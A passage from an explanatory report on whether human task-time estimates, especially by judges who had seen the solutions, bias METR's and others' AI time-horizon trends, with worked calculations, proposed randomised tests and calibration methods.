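| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes | 1.7 |
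| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes | 0.8 |

METR's seven baselines give a slope *k* of about 0.40 between the easiest range and the one-to-four-hour range. Dividing 70 days by 0.40 gives a doubling time of about 173 days, which is longer than the doubling time on METR's own tasks. But the result depends on how many minutes "under 15 minutes" is taken to mean.

| Value assigned to the easiest range | Slope *k* | Doubling time after dividing by *k* |
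|---|---|---|
| 3.9 minutes (METR's choice) | 0.40 | 173 days |
| 7.1 minutes | 0.49 | 143 days |
| 10 minutes | 0.56 | 125 days |
| 15 minutes | 0.67 | 105 days |

The two trends would agree exactly if "under 15 minutes" were read as about seven minutes. That reading is reasonable, but so are others that would make the trends disagree.

The small sample of timed tasks is a bigger problem. If the true average for the easy issues were 6 minutes, at the low end of the plausible range, *k* would be 0.9 and the doubling time would be about 78 days, leaving almost nothing to correct. At the high end, three hours, *k* would be below zero, which would mean that issues rated as harder take people less time. These calculations show how a plausible error in the estimates could double a measured rate of progress, but we can't use them to determine the real doubling time on SWE-bench Verified.

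A straight line through the logarithms of the six models' horizons has a slope of about 0.44, close to the 0.40 estimate of *k* from the baselines. This slope could serve as a second estimate of *k*, but it treats the horizons on METR's tasks as the truth, so using it to correct the SWE-bench trend would largely reproduce METR's own trend. Other differences between the two sets of tasks would also change the slope. For instance, models may do better on SWE-bench than expected from the issues' true lengths if they saw the public fixes in training, and newer models may have seen more of them.

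Even after a correction, the SWE-bench horizons don't fully match those on METR's tasks. Applying the line through METR's two baseline averages raises Claude 3 Opus's SWE-bench horizon from 0.8 minutes to about 18, and o1's from 51 minutes to about 93. Both are more than twice as long as the same model's horizon on METR's tasks. A constant ratio like this doesn't affect the doubling time, but it suggests that the benchmarks differ in more than their human times. The corrected figure for Claude 3 Opus is also an extrapolation, because its original horizon is far below 3.9 minutes, the shortest time assigned to any SWE-bench task.

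The 143-day doubling time that the correction is supposed to match is also uncertain. In exploratory work on their longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about three months for 2024 models. With so few models and such a short period, the SWE-bench trend and METR's could differ by a lot even if the annotators' time estimates were unbiased.

Even a well-measured *k* of 0.40 wouldn't show that seeing the fixes had made the trend look faster. If we ignore random error, *k* is the slope of measured against blind times, multiplied by the slope of blind against informed times. Only the second slope comes from seeing the solution, and we can't measure it on SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark has no blind estimates.

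### Trends on other benchmarks

METR compared its trend with trends on nine existing benchmarks and found exponential or faster growth wherever it could measure a horizon. Horizons on the software and reasoning benchmarks doubled every two to six months, and METR concluded that the doubling time of about four months on its own tasks was probably not an outlier. But few of the human times for these benchmarks came from timing people on the full set of tasks.

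| Benchmark | Source of the human times |
|---|---|
| WebArena (using websites) | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | A METR researcher timed himself on 28 problems |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Two experts' time annotations for each question |
| SWE-bench Verified | Annotators who had seen the fix |
| OSWorld (using desktop software) | Length of demonstrations |
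| RLBench (controlling a robot) | Length of demonstrations |
| LiveCodeBench (coding puzzles) | Rule of thumb of 8, 20 or 40 minutes by difficulty |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | Assumed division of a three-hour exam among 15 questions |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | Length of the video |

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of solution-informed estimates. Task times taken from demonstrations could have a similar problem, since a demonstrator may already know the steps, and the recording would then show mostly execution time. Horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. If newcomers needed three times as long as the demonstrators on OSWorld, its horizons would be three times longer but still far shorter than those for software and reasoning. The doubling time would change only if that factor differed between short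 and long tasks.

METR warns that the trends are fairly sensitive to the distribution of task lengths, as Mock AIME shows. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, then divided each time by the estimated chance that a strong student would get the question right, which fell from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. This adjustment makes sense if the aim is to count all the time people would spend before one of them succeeded, but it also widens the range of times from fivefold to about 49-fold. METR found a doubling time of about three months using the adjusted times. It would be roughly seven months without the adjustment, because *k* would be log 5 / log 49, or about 0.41.

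LiveCodeBench shows why we can't determine *k* from the steepness of a fitted curve. Its curve was much steeper than the one for METR's tasks, as it would be if *k* were above 1 and hard puzzles took even longer than the rule of thumb says. But METR calculated that to explain the whole difference, hard puzzles would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones instead of five times, which would mean a *k* of about 2.3. METR thinks this is unlikely and suspects that the hard puzzles are also harder in ways that don't add to the time humans need.

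The slowest trend in the comparison is for Tesla's driving software, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR calculated it by converting the distance the software covers between human interventions into driving time, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of task difficulty. But driving differs so much from coding that we can't use it to judge whether the faster trends are exaggerated.

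### How exposed are the current trends?

The estimates matter most for tasks about as long as the best models can now complete. In METR's January 2026 collection, 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (84%) had only estimated times, compared with 29% of all tasks in the data that Fithian analysed.

At that point, the exposure was still limited. The best model in the January data, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 12 hours. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning to its measurements page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To measure a horizon that long, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, and most of those have estimated times.

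Changing the tasks has already moved METR's trend as much as a substantial bias would. When METR enlarged its task collection in January, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A *k* of 1.26 would produce the same change and would make the underestimation ratio about three times as high for 16-hour tasks as for 15-minute ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It also revised the human times for 26 tasks, but the published totals don't separate the effect of those revisions from that of adding and removing tasks.

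METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), has an appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people. According to Newsroom America, the update also adds more open-ended tasks. The times for these may be especially hard to estimate from one example of a good answer. Unless METR timed people on most of the new long tasks, its trend will depend even more on estimates than it did in January.

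The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking ability in a similar way and depends on even fewer long tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that experts completed timed attempts at just over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or longer, and AISI has few baselines for those.

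In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon for an 80% success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A *k* of about 1.15 would shorten the doubling time as much as leaving out the most influential model did. An 80% horizon is shorter than a 50% one, so it depends less on the longest tasks, but those tasks still help determine the curve.

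Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than that trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text they could process. AISI can't yet tell whether progress has sped up. The models failed too rarely for the results to set much of an upper limit on their horizons, and more accurate human times for the same six tasks wouldn't change that.

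## How can the bias be measured and reduced?

The most direct way to measure the bias is to choose at random who sees the reference solution, then compare the two groups' estimates. Timing other people on the same tasks would also show which group's estimates were closer to the actual times. None of the studies described so far did both for estimates of task times.

### A randomised test

Such an experiment could run as follows.

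1. Choose tasks that existing estimates put at anything from a few minutes to several days, with similar numbers at each length.
2. Tell the judges whose time to estimate, such as an engineer with five years' experience who has never seen the code. Tell them when the clock starts, and ask for the time by which half of such engineers would finish. They should answer in minutes, because a range like "under 15 minutes" can hide a large error.
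3. For each task, pick half of the judges at random and show them the solution. Give everyone the same description and the same amount of time.
4. Hire other people who fit the description, withhold the solution and time them. Record when people give up as well as when they finish.

When a separate random draw for each task determines which judges see the solution, every judge sees some solutions and not others. A judge who tends to give high estimates then raises the average estimates with and without the solution by about the same factor.

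Researchers can measure the bias by dividing the blind estimates by the informed ones, then sort the tasks by measured time to see whether it grows with difficulty. One slow attempt can't inflate this ratio because it doesn't include measured time, unlike the ratio of measured to estimated time, which the same sorting distorted in an earlier example.

Testing whether the bias exists requires no timed attempts at the tasks and could take little work. Suppose that judges' estimates of the same task vary with a standard deviation of 1 on a natural log scale, so that a typical judge is off from the average by a factor of about 2.7. About 33 blind and 33 informed estimates would then give an 80% chance of detecting a bias that halves the estimates. At 15 minutes each, they would take about 17 hours. Detecting a bias that is twice as large for the longer half of the tasks as for the shorter half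 would take about four times as many estimates. Finding out whether the bias makes the estimates worse does require timed attempts, which take far more work.

### Blind first, then informed

A judge who has read the one-line fix to the web shop's bug can no longer give a blind estimate. Asking them to ignore the fix would be much like the warning in the anagram experiment, which helped only a little, if at all. The same judge can give both estimates if the blind one comes first. They read the bug report, write down 90 minutes, then read the fix and estimate again.

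A judge who has just estimated 90 minutes may keep the second estimate too close to the first to avoid looking inconsistent. This would make the bias look smaller than it is. Researchers can check for this by comparing these second estimates with estimates from judges who saw the fix from the start.

Benchmark builders could adopt this order with almost no extra work. OpenAI's form had developers open the fix before they read the issue. If developers had estimated the time after reading the issue and again after seeing the fix, SWE-bench Verified would have both kinds of estimate for every task. Keeping both seems wise, since the exam study by Sam and colleagues suggests that seeing the answer sometimes improves a judgement. Once some of the tasks have measured times, researchers can test which estimate, or combination of the two, predicts those times best.

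### Correcting estimates with a timed sample

Researchers can still use biased estimates if they know how far off they are. To find out, they time a random subset of the tasks and fit a line:

log measured time = *a* + *k* × log estimated time

They then use the line to correct the estimates for the remaining tasks, a method called *calibration*. Suppose that tasks estimated at 30 minutes take an hour on average and those estimated at 8 hours take 32. The underestimation ratio doubles from 2 to 4 while the estimate grows 16-fold, so *k* is 1.25. Using the line, they would correct a two-hour estimate to about 5.7 hours.

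The line corrects for forgotten set-up, general optimism and the effect of seeing the solution all at once. Researchers can use it without knowing how much each contributes, though they can't work that out from the line. It corrects estimates only on average, so if judges put both the double charge and a simple typo at 20 minutes, both get the same corrected time.

The line becomes more reliable as people time more tasks. Suppose the log of the ratio has a standard deviation of 1 from task to task, and researchers know this figure in advance. With *n* timed tasks, the 95% interval for the average ratio extends by a factor of e^(1.96/√*n*) in each direction. The table also gives the margin for *k*, assuming estimates are spread evenly on a log scale from 15 minutes to 16 hours.

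| Tasks timed | Average ratio known to within a factor of | Slope *k* known to within |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 | ±0.8 |
| 25 | 1.5 | ±0.33 |
| 100 | 1.2 | ±0.16 |

With four tasks, an observed ratio of 3 could reflect a true ratio anywhere from 1.1 to 8, a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. This range assumes that researchers already know the spread. If they had to estimate it from the same four tasks, the factor would be about 4.9, and the range would widen to about 0.6 to 15.

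The slope determines whether a trend is distorted, and it is harder to measure than the average. A study of 25 tasks couldn't reliably distinguish a *k* of 1.25 from a *k* of 1. Timing only the shortest and longest tasks would narrow the margin of error for 100 tasks to about ±0.09, but it would miss any bend in between. If the estimates were right, one attempt at each of 100 tasks would take about 380 hours. At the hourly rate Kwa and colleagues use for engineers, this would cost about $54,000, before allowing for failures.

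The assumed standard deviation of 1 is realistic. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares estimates with later successful baselines and finds a standard deviation of 1.05, which puts about 80% of estimates within a factor of four of the true time. A single successful baseline is only somewhat more accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.78, or 80% within a factor of three. METR doesn't report whether the estimates were too low on average, or whether the error changed with task length. Comparing the same pairs of estimates and baselines could give a first answer to both questions, but only for tasks that someone completed.

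METR also tried to remove the effect of noise in its task times on the models' horizons. It added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but made no substantial difference for models before Opus 4.5. The correction is very uncertain, because when METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from nothing to a 150% increase.

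METR's method also assumes that the errors average out to zero on a log scale. If people who have seen the solutions consistently guess too low on long tasks, removing the noise alone would shorten horizons that are already too short. Calibrating on a random sample that includes long tasks would correct for the noise and the bias together.

Researchers shouldn't extend the line beyond the task lengths that people have timed. For the earlier judge, who forgets both the set-up and a fast-growing search, a line through the 10-minute and one-hour estimates gives a corrected time of 7.7 hours when the judge estimates 8. The task really takes 47 hours, so the correction makes the estimate slightly worse.

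This mistake is easy to make with METR's data, because the tasks without baselines are the long ones. In a post on the limits of its method, METR relays a warning from its researcher Tom Cunningham that a consistent error in the long estimates could mislead people about how much progress sped up in 2025.

### When the measured times are too low

METR's measured times are probably too low themselves, since they include only the people who succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post that compares AI models with the engineers METR timed, argues that the weaker engineers would have taken longer if they had kept going. The published times therefore describe the engineers who did best on each task rather than the average engineer.

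A failed attempt still contains information, because someone who gives up after five hours has shown that five hours wasn't enough for them. *Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can account for these incomplete, or *censored*, times. Suppose five engineers attempt a task. Three finish, in 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two give up after 5. The median of the successful times is 3 hours. But the other two would have needed more than 5 hours, so the median for all five is 4 hours.

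The usual methods also assume that people who quit would have needed no longer than similar people who carried on. *NeuralSurv* (2025), a paper on survival models, states the formal condition that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the time observation stops must be independent of the time the event would have happened.

METR's payment scheme probably broke this condition, because it gave people who were stuck a reason to quit. If the two engineers in the example had given up after one hour instead of five, the standard calculation would treat them as typical and give a median of 3 hours, even if they had quit because they were far from a solution. Paying people for their time whether or not they succeed, and asking why they stopped, would make failed attempts more useful.

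METR accepts that survival analysis would increase its estimates of task times, but it left out failed attempts because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

A simpler adjustment is to divide the human time by the human success rate, as METR did for Mock AIME and OSWorld. People succeeded at 72.36% of OSWorld tasks, so METR multiplied the human time for each task by about 1.38.

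Dividing the average time of successful attempts by the success rate gives the total time spent per success only if failed attempts take as long, on average, as successful ones. In the example with five engineers, three succeeded in an average of 3 hours, so this calculation gives 5 hours. But the engineers spent 19 hours altogether, or about 6.3 hours per success, because the failed attempts took longer.

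METR didn't make this adjustment to its own tasks, and notes that this may make its horizons look short compared with those in other domains. The adjustment could also change the trend. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and according to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, the curve fitted to their results gives a 22% success rate at 16 hours. Dividing task lengths by these rates would double the length of the 1.5-hour tasks and multiply the length of the 16-hour tasks by about 4.5, which is equivalent to a *k* of about 1.35. This correction is probably too large, because it counts every contractor who quit to earn more elsewhere as evidence that the task was long.

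The choice of average matters less for the trend. METR says arithmetic means would be about 25% higher than the geometric means it uses, but a 25% difference at every task length wouldn't change the doubling time. With a standard deviation of 0.78 and many attempts at each task, the difference would be about 36%, but small samples often include no very slow attempts. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean partly because it predicts AI models' success better.

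### Competition times and commit times

Hacking competitions time far more people than researchers could afford to pay. Zhang, Perry and colleagues took the 40 tasks in *Cybench* from four competitions, which each had between about 500 and 4,493 teams. The fastest team's time on each task ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes.

The fastest time tends to be shorter when more teams take part. If teams' times vary as much as those of METR's baseliners, the fastest of 10 teams typically needs about a third as long as the median team, and the fastest of 4,493 needs about a seventeenth as long. These estimates assume that every team tries the task and that the times follow a log-normal distribution even at the extremes, so the second figure is very rough.

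If fewer teams attempt the hardest challenges, the gap between the fastest and median teams will be smaller on those challenges. First-solve times would then underestimate typical times most on the easy challenges, making AI progress look too fast. Timing ordinary professionals on a sample of the same challenges would show how to convert the first-solve times Peters used into typical professional times.

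Using the median participant's time avoids the problem of relying on the fastest team's. Hack The Box, a company that runs such competitions, rates a challenge by the median participant's time from first opening its files to submitting the answer. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, used this measure for Palisade Research, an AI safety group. In a competition with 8,129 human teams, they found that AI agents had a 50% horizon of about an hour, measured in the median participant's time.

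This clock has other weaknesses. It keeps running while people sleep or work on something else, so a team that downloads everything on the first morning will look slow. If three teammates work together on a challenge for an hour, it records one hour instead of three hours of labour. It also stops only when someone submits a correct answer, so it gives no time for those who fail, and the people who solve a hard challenge are probably more skilled than those who solve an easy one. The "median participant" would then be a stronger hacker on the hard challenges, which would make those challenges look shorter than they are.

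Using the same teams for every challenge would reduce this last problem. Petrov and Volkov recalculated the horizon with different shares of the top teams counted as experts, and the results were of a similar order of magnitude. This supports the rough size of the horizon, but estimating a doubling time requires more precision.

Code repositories record the time of every commit (a saved set of changes) but not when work on it began, so commit times alone don't provide reliable baselines for how long tasks take. In the web shop example, suppose the bug report had been open for three weeks and the engineer made her last commit on other work at five the previous evening. She commits the fix at 12:05, three hours and five minutes after starting. Counting from the bug report gives three weeks, counting from her previous commit gives about 19 hours, and counting from the first commit on this bug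 to the last gives zero, because she made only one.

That last method usefully leaves out nights and meetings, but it also leaves out the search for the solution, so an estimate that omits the search could look accurate by comparison. Commits also come mostly from people who know the code and work much faster than newcomers. Time logs that developers keep as they work, like those Anthropic used to check Claude's estimates, are a better source if the developers start the timer before they start looking for the solution.

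### Asking about the search separately

Changing the question may also reduce the bias. Instead of one total, the judge could give separate times for finding the cause, trying approaches that fail and writing the fix. Someone who would have said 20 minutes for the double charge then has to estimate how long finding the cause took, and may realise that it can't be zero.

The evidence so far doesn't show that estimating investigation time separately reduces the bias. The AI models in *BRIDGE* did this and were still poor at telling the longer tasks apart, but they hadn't seen the fixes, so this wasn't a test of the bias. In Böhme and colleagues' experiment, some engineers found it hard to separate diagnosis from patching even for bugs they had just worked on. Someone who has only read the fix would presumably find it harder.

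Separate questions might also just raise every estimate, as the warning did in the anagram experiment, without helping judges tell which tasks are long.

It might work better to ask the judge for specific guesses before showing them the solution. The judge reads the bug report and writes down the first three places they would look, with the time it would take to rule out each one. For the web shop, they might write "payment provider's logs, one hour" before learning that the logs are irrelevant. After reading the fix, the judge can keep the times for the wrong guesses in the total.

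Researchers could test both procedures by adding groups to the randomised experiment. They would need to check whether the new estimates follow the measured times more closely from task to task, since simply doubling every estimate would also make the estimates higher.

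## How far could the trend move if the bias stays unmeasured?

Researchers can test how much METR's trend depends on estimated times without timing anyone else. They can drop the estimated tasks, add random errors to the times, or assume a bias and recalculate. They can also compare the trend with measures of AI progress that use no human times. These checks can't establish whether a bias exists, only how much it would matter. In the worked example below, a moderate bias moves the date when AI reaches a one-month horizon five months earlier or seven months later.

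### Dropping the estimated tasks

In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor who distrusted METR's figure for his own task tried the first check. He rebuilt METR's analysis and reran it using only the tasks with baselines. The trend hardly changed. With or without the estimated tasks, it reached month-long tasks before 2030, or around 2028 if he used only models since GPT-4o.

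This surprised him, and he suggested two explanations. METR may have been good at removing bias from its estimates. Or most of the estimated tasks may have been so hard that no model solved them, in which case errors in their lengths would barely affect the fitted curves.

If the second explanation is right, the result won't hold for stronger models. If a model's odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 each time the task length doubles, a model with a one-hour horizon has about a 9% chance of completing a 16-hour task and a 5% chance of completing a 32-hour one. It will probably fail either way, so the length METR records hardly matters. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, the chances are 50% and 36%, so the recorded length matters much more. Horizons were still under an hour when the contributor did his analysis, and he warned that errors in the estimates might matter for the next year's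 models.

The lack of change could also mean that two errors cancelled out. The contributor worried that the estimates overstated how long hard tasks take, but people who had seen the solutions might have underestimated it.

Repeating the check on METR's January 2026 collection would remove most of the information about long tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper on AI-driven growth, counts 96 tasks whose lengths come from timing skilled professionals. METR timed its own staff on another 66 tasks, all very short. The remaining 66 of the 228 tasks were timed in neither way, and they make up about 41% of the tasks that take a minute or more.

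Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times. The collection contains five RE-Bench tasks, whose length METR fixed at eight hours, so these may be the same five. If they are, dropping the estimated tasks would leave no task longer than eight hours, and any horizon above that would be an extrapolation.

Removing tasks can also change the trend for reasons unrelated to the estimates. When the contributor kept only HCAST tasks that METR had never made public, his projected date for month-long tasks moved to mid-2039. METR staff pointed out that he had removed all the tasks under a minute, which the analysis needs to measure early models. After he put those back, the date was mid-2030.

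A statistician who works with METR has also calculated horizons from only the baselined tasks in the older collection, and described the results in a comment on *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis by Moss (2026). The 50% horizons were often somewhat longer than METR's, though mostly within the margins of error. The statistician thought the selection of data explained part of the increase. The comment doesn't give a doubling time.

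Researchers could test for the bias by keeping the estimated tasks and comparing how often models solve estimated and timed tasks of the same recorded length. METR's public data label each time as a baseline or an estimate, which makes this comparison possible. If the estimates are too low, the estimated tasks take longer than recorded, and models should fail them more often than the timed ones. But many estimated tasks have no baseline because people failed them, so they may be harder for reasons other than length.

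### Adding random errors

In the test described earlier, Kwa and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations, multiplying every task's time by a random factor based on how much real baseline times vary. Each simulation gave a new date for a one-month horizon. In a post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says the errors had minimal impact on the results.

The test can't reveal an error shared by all the long tasks, because the random factors only scatter the times around their recorded values.

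If a simulation gives each of the 26 long tasks without baselines an independent error, typically a factor of two in either direction, the errors mostly cancel and the tasks' geometric mean typically moves by only about 15%. The chance that the mean at least doubles is about one in six million, so 10,000 simulations would almost certainly not include a doubling.

METR also argues in its post that even an error that varies with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. As the earlier calculations showed, this argument is good for the trend since 2019 but much weaker for the recent rise from one hour to 16 hours.

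### What METR tested in March 2026

METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions goes further than the 2025 paper by measuring the errors in task times and trying to correct for them. Removing the estimated effect of random noise cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to about seven and a half hours.

Before the correction, four ways of fitting the curve gave Opus 4.6 horizons of roughly 8 to 12 hours. Afterwards, all four gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Their closer agreement makes the lower figure more believable if the errors are random, but if all the long estimates are too low, the four methods could agree on a horizon that is too short.

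METR also tested whether overestimated times for long tasks could explain the long horizons. It counted every task above eight hours as exactly eight hours and refitted the curves. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10–15%, but some stayed above eight hours, so METR concluded that extreme overestimates weren't responsible.

METR had good reason to look for overestimates, since noise tends to make the longest recorded times too long. But seeing the solution may push estimates down, and METR didn't also test the effect of making the long tasks longer. The two effects could partly cancel, and neither the cap nor the noise correction can separate them.

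Noise in the recorded task times affects the 80% horizon differently. If a task recorded as one hour really takes five, a model that fails it will look unreliable on short tasks. METR estimates that correcting for noise might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, although anything from no change to a 50% increase is plausible.

Other choices mattered about as much as the noise. Reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mainly because it had done very well on a few RE-Bench tasks. If horizons double every four months, a cut of 35–40% equals about two and a half to three months of progress, while the effect of the eight-hour cap equals less than one month. METR considers the biggest sources of uncertainty in its analysis to be the choice of tasks and the use of human time as an imperfect measure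 of difficulty for AI.

### Assuming a bias and recalculating

Suppose the best model has a measured horizon of 16 hours, horizons double every four months, and the target is one working month, or 167 hours. Suppose also that estimates are exactly right for one-hour tasks and that the slope *k* is the same at all lengths. A task estimated at *t* hours then really takes *t*^*k* hours, and the true doubling time is 4/*k* months. The time needed to reach the target is

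months = (4/*k*) × (log₂ 167 − *k* log₂ 16) ≈ 29.5/*k* − 16

| Assumption | True horizon now | True doubling time | Months to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 | 4 hours | 8 months | 43.1 |
| *k* = 0.8 | 9.2 hours | 5 months | 20.9 |
| No bias (*k* = 1) | 16 hours | 4 months | 13.5 |
| *k* = 1.2 | 27.9 hours | 3.3 months | 8.6 |
| *k* = 1.5 | 64 hours | 2.7 months | 3.7 |
| All tasks take twice the estimate | 32 hours | 4 months | 9.5 |

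These figures are calculations rather than forecasts. They depend on growth continuing at its present rate and on the same *k* applying to tasks much longer than any in METR's collection.

When *k* is 1.2, the date moves almost five months earlier, 3.2 months because the model's true horizon is already longer than it seems and 1.7 because it is also growing faster. If the estimates were right for 16-hour tasks, only the growth rate would change, and the model would need 11.3 months with *k* at 1.2 or 16.9 months with *k* at 0.8. The date therefore depends on both *k* and the task length at which the estimates are accurate.

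A uniform twofold underestimate of task times doesn't change the doubling time, but if that is four months, models reach any given horizon four months earlier than forecast. Kwa and colleagues argue that such constant errors matter much less than errors in the growth rate. In their example, OpenAI's o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes and needs eight doublings to reach a month, which takes 4.8 years. Halving its horizon adds 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time adds 4.8. But a model with a 16-hour horizon needs only 3.4 doublings, so a twofold error, which equals one doubling, is a much larger share of the remaining time.

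### Which values of *k* are reasonable?

A value of *k* is easier to judge by what it implies about particular tasks. If estimates are right at one hour, 16-hour tasks really take 1.7 times as long as estimated when *k* is 1.2, and 0.57 times as long when *k* is 0.8.

Random error alone could produce a *k* of about 0.81, even if the judges are right on average. This assumes that true task lengths are spread evenly on a log scale from one minute to 30 hours, and that every task has an estimate whose error has the standard deviation of 1.05 that METR found. Many of METR's tasks have measured times instead, which are more accurate and would bring *k* closer to 1, but the estimated tasks are mostly long and cover a narrower range, which would lower it.

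At the other end, the earlier adjustment for people who failed tasks gave a *k* of about 1.35, which is probably too high. A working range of 0.8 to 1.2 therefore seems reasonable, but it is a judgement and not a confidence interval. The value of 0.4 from the six timed SWE-bench tasks falls well outside this range but is very uncertain.

METR's finding that about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true time suggests a wider range for *k*. If estimates are right at one hour but off by a factor of four at 16 hours, *k* is 0.5 or 1.5. The errors could be larger on tasks that nobody completed. The statistician who commented on Moss's post had heard that only 60% of estimates for some tasks were within a factor of three, compared with the roughly 70% implied by METR's standard deviation.

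Moving *k* from 0.8 to 1.2 changes the date by about 12 months. METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. With no bias, those two values give 11.9 and 17.9 months in the example, a difference of six months. METR's interval doesn't account for an error shared by the long tasks, so anyone who relies on it could be much too confident about the date.

The shape of the growth curve affects the forecast about as much as the assumed bias does. Moss found that four shapes fit METR's data equally well. His average date for a one-month horizon is September 2028 if growth is exponential and November 2027 if it accelerates along a quadratic curve. He treats the human times as exact and warns that this makes his intervals too narrow.

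A more realistic calculation would change only the estimated times and refit every model's curve. Researchers could double or halve the estimates, or multiply them by a factor that grows with task length. The trend would probably move less than in the table, because the timed tasks would still help determine each model's horizon. Calibrating the estimates on a timed sample would replace these assumed factors with measured ones.

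Errors in the trend also carry over into models that use it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* multiplies the growth rate of time horizons by a number that describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. The paper calculates that number from better data, using only timed tasks, but takes the growth rate from METR's whole collection, so the errors don't cancel. If the same biased times went into both, a constant *k* would cancel, because it multiplies the growth rate and divides the other number.

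### Comparing with an index that uses no human times

Researchers can also measure AI progress without knowing how long any task takes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses models' scores on many benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. Estimated capability rose linearly over time, even though the method uses no information about dates or computing power. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

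This index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon both follow a straight line, but the two could agree perfectly even if METR's times were biased. Suppose three models score 10, 11 and 12 on the index and have measured horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours, so each extra point makes the horizon four times as long. If *k* is 1.2, the true horizons are about 1, 5.3 and 27.9 hours. Each extra point then makes the horizon about 5.3 times as long, and the straight line fits just as well.

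Nguyen and Fithian found an especially close match between models' ability scores and METR's horizons. They calculated the scores from the models' results on METR's tasks, then stretched and shifted them to fit the horizons. The rescaled scores explained 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. But stretching the scores can hide any constant *k*, and shifting them can hide any uniform error. The match also isn't independent evidence, because the scores come from the same tasks as the horizons and their method uses the human times to help estimate how hard those tasks are.

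An index based on other benchmarks could be more useful for checking a sudden change in the trend's speed. If METR's horizons began growing faster while the index rose steadily, errors in the estimates for long tasks would be one possible cause. If both sped up at the same time, those errors would be less likely to explain all of the change.

Even then, a mismatch wouldn't prove that the estimates were wrong, because one point on an index may not always correspond to the same number of doublings in a model's horizon. Between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found the link between human time and difficulty nearly flat, a small gain in ability can lengthen the horizon several times. They see no reason to expect the link to be linear for tasks longer than the current ones either. To convert an index score into hours, researchers would need tasks of known length, and they have mostly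 estimates for tasks above eight hours.
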